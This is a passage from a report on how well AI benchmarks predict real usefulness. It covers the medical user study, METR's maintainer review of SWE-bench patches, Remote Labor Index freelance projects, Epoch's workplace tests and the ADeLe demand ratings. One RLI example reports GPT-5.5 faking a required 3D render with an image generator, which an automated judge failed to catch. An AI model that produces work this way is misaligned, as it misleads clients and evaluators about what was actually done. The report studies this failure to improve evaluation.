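The models did well on medical exam questions, but those scores would have been a badly misleading guide to whether they would help users here. Testing the models alone on the actual cases would have been just as misleading about naming conditions, because they could do that almost perfectly on their own. The difficulty arose in the conversation, where users left out important symptoms and often failed to pick out the right suggestion when the model made one.

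The researchers also had a language model play the patient, the usual way to make such a test more realistic without paying people. The simulated patients did better than the real ones, and their results did not predict where real users would fail. A test can therefore include a realistic case, open-ended answers and several turns of conversation, and still miss the failures that occur with real users.

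The participants were acting out written cases, and people might describe their own symptoms more carefully. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But the models scored high when working alone, so improving their medical knowledge would not have helped these users much.

### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

The people who maintain a software project care about more than whether a repair passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They also want code that is readable, follows the project's conventions and doesn't break something the tests don't cover. The evaluation group METR measured the difference in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.)

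Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and decided whether they would accept each one. They did not know which changes came from models. They also reviewed 47 changes written by people that the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of them, so some rejections reflect differences of opinion between maintainers.

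METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. After the adjustment, acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points lower on average than the share of changes that passed the tests. Roughly half of the changes that passed would have been rejected.

The adjustment is imprecise because it is based on only 47 changes. The 95% interval for the 68% runs from about 54% to 80%, so the 34% after adjustment could be anywhere from about 43% to 63%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. But without any adjustment, the gap was even larger, at 35 points.

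Across the 95 problems in the study, the five models passed the tests in about 56% of attempts, but METR's unadjusted figures imply that maintainers would accept about 21% of the models' changes. Some rejected changes had only style faults, but others broke different parts of the program or didn't fix the original problem.

A knowledge score would not have estimated the acceptance rate and would have helped little in comparing the models. The oldest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had already scored about 89% on MMLU, which left little room for improvement. On METR's sample, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of 95 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 63, so the task score at least showed a large improvement. It was less reliable for close comparisons, because GPT-5 passed on 61 problems but the maintainers found its code quality substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

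METR's result and OpenAI's finding that many SWE-bench tests reject working repairs can both be true, since a test may demand a particular function name and ignore unreadable code. METR found a wrongly rejected repair in only one of the 27 problems it checked for this, while OpenAI deliberately examined problems that its model often failed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* attributes such faults to the fact that developers write the tests to check one specific change, often after a long discussion, and not to judge every possible solution.

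The models in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, while a developer whose change is rejected can usually revise it. METR suspects that better instructions would fix many of the style problems, so it doesn't regard the gap as a limit on what the models could do. METR also found some evidence that acceptance had improved more slowly than test scores, by about 10 percentage points a year, but this mostly disappeared when it included only the best model available at each time.

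### Complete freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for clients. They include architectural plans, product designs, animations, games and data analysis. Each has a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours (mean 28.9) and cost a median of $200 (mean $633).

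People judge every result, and they count a project as completed if the model's work is at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried rubrics, but found that work could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best result, 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), citing Anthropic's published comparisons, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, a difference of one project out of 240.

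GDPval also compares models' work with that of professionals, and two of OpenAI's models have results on both benchmarks. Based on GDPval, one would have expected far higher scores on the other benchmark.

| Model | GDPval, wins or ties against professionals | RLI, projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, but the scores are very different. RLI projects take longer and involve much more design, video and 3D modelling, which require specialised software. RLI's standard is also stricter, because work that is slightly better than a mediocre professional's can still fail if a client wouldn't accept it. Both benchmarks are realistic, so calling a benchmark realistic doesn't tell a reader how far its scores apply to other work.

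Question sets would have been no better at predicting the level of performance on RLI projects. GPT-6 Astra answers 96% of the questions in GPQA Diamond correctly but completes only about a fifth of the projects. Humanity's Last Exam would at least have predicted which of two models did better, since Fable 5.2 scores 17 points higher than Astra there and completes twice as many projects. However, this comparison covers only one pair of models, and their Humanity's Last Exam results come from Anthropic.

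Some of the rise in RLI scores is due to the set-up. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave models a full desktop with over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each draft until it approved one or spending reached the limit, which was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. These changes make the test more like real use, where people also choose good tools, but harder to use for measuring how much the models themselves improved.

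Mazeika and colleagues report that the human judges agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but it is hard to tell from this how reliable the judging was, because nearly all the work failed. Two judges who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). Now that a model completes 41% of the projects, the agreement rate on its work will be more informative.

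An automated judge ranked the models well but overstated the newest ones' success. It put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human judges, and Opus 4.8's at 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to build a 3D model of a bathroom and produce a realistic picture from it. It built a crude 3D model and made the picture with an image generator instead. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges are still poor at operating that kind of software.

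Longer projects were no harder for the models than shorter ones, which is surprising because errors can compound over a long project. Models failed at some short projects, such as transcribing music, and succeeded at some that take a person many hours. This finding is tentative because GPT-5.5 completed only about 15 projects, too few to show a clear trend. But it suggests that the kind of work can matter more than its length, so a model's success rate on coding tasks may not predict its success rate on design projects of the same length.

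### What realistic tasks still leave out

RLI is still a sample of convenient projects. Mazeika and colleagues ruled out 21 of the 64 work categories on the freelance platform Upwork, for reasons such as requiring physical work or taking months to show results, and the final set covers 23. They also removed projects that required talking to a client, and each brief had to contain everything needed to finish the job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on RLI and GDPval to correlate with real usefulness, but conclude that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole job.

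Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work to get closer to evaluating a whole job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, for which the models have to gather context themselves. The tests covered 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standard Epoch AI expects of human work.

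Epoch AI later repeated the test with newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest values on its general capabilities index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for an employee. The test used only eleven tasks, all from one research organisation, whose staff may be unusually strict about work they know well. Still, the result suggests that a top ranking does not show that a model is ready for a job.

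Even an accurate success rate on realistic projects doesn't predict how demand for the work will change. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that clients were changing which freelance services they asked for and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible that clients who can get part of a project from a model will hire people for a different part or for a bigger project.

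Question sets still cover a far wider range of material for the same effort. RLI has only about ten projects for each of its 23 categories. To get them, Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers and collected 550 projects, most of which didn't make it into the benchmark.

Questions can also isolate a gap in knowledge, which makes them better at predicting failure than success. A model that doesn't know that two drugs interact dangerously, and can't look it up, will probably miss the interaction in practice. But a model that correctly answers a question about the interaction may still overlook the second drug in a patient's notes.

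### ADeLe: rating items by what they demand

ADeLe (annotated demand levels) combines the two kinds of evidence. Researchers rate how much of each ability every benchmark item requires, rather than whether the benchmark resembles a job. They then use a model's successes and failures to predict how it will do on new items. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced the method with 18 rating scales, 63 kinds of task from existing benchmarks and 15 language models. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes the ratings as the requirements a fully competent solver would have to meet.

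Some scales cover abilities, such as reasoning and searching through text, or knowledge of different fields. Others cover further sources of difficulty, such as an item's length or how unusual it is. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A language model rates the items using written rubrics, because rating thousands by hand would take too long. For each scale, the researchers plot the tested model's success rate against the level of demand. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

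The band's accounts from earlier in the report can serve as a simplified example, with invented ratings:

| Scale | Four-option question | Workplace task | A model's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of accounting | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Calculation | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Searching through sources | 0 | 4 | 3 |

The model will probably answer the question correctly, because its abilities are well above what the question demands. It will probably fail the workplace task, because that task requires more searching than it can reliably do. According to the ratings, it already knows enough accounting, so teaching it more would not help.

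The researchers train a separate program, called an assessor, to predict success on a particular item from the item's full set of ratings and the model's past results. Microsoft, whose researchers helped develop ADeLe, reported that the assessor predicted success or failure correctly about 88% of the time for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. It did better than programs that worked directly from the question's text, especially on tasks and benchmarks not in the training data.

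How impressive an assessor's 88% accuracy is depends on how often the model succeeds. If the model gets 80% of items right, always predicting success would be correct 80% of the time, and the assessor makes 40% fewer mistakes than that. If the model gets half the items right, the assessor makes 76% fewer mistakes than always predicting success.

The ratings can also show what a benchmark measures, which directly checks its content and discriminant validity. According to the ratings, civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also required specialist knowledge and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. TimeQA, a test of reasoning about time, had only medium-difficulty questions, so it could not distinguish between two weak models or two strong ones.

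ADeLe has not yet been shown to predict performance in real use. Its accuracy figures come from benchmark items with known answers, and most of these items are much shorter than a freelance project. A language model's ratings of the items may also contain errors that people would notice only by rating the items themselves. Rating a task also requires knowing its demands in advance, which is easy for an exam question but hard for a project whose difficulties emerge halfway through. In the medical trial, a rating based on the written case would have missed the main demand on the model, which was to get the necessary information from a person who didn't know what mattered.
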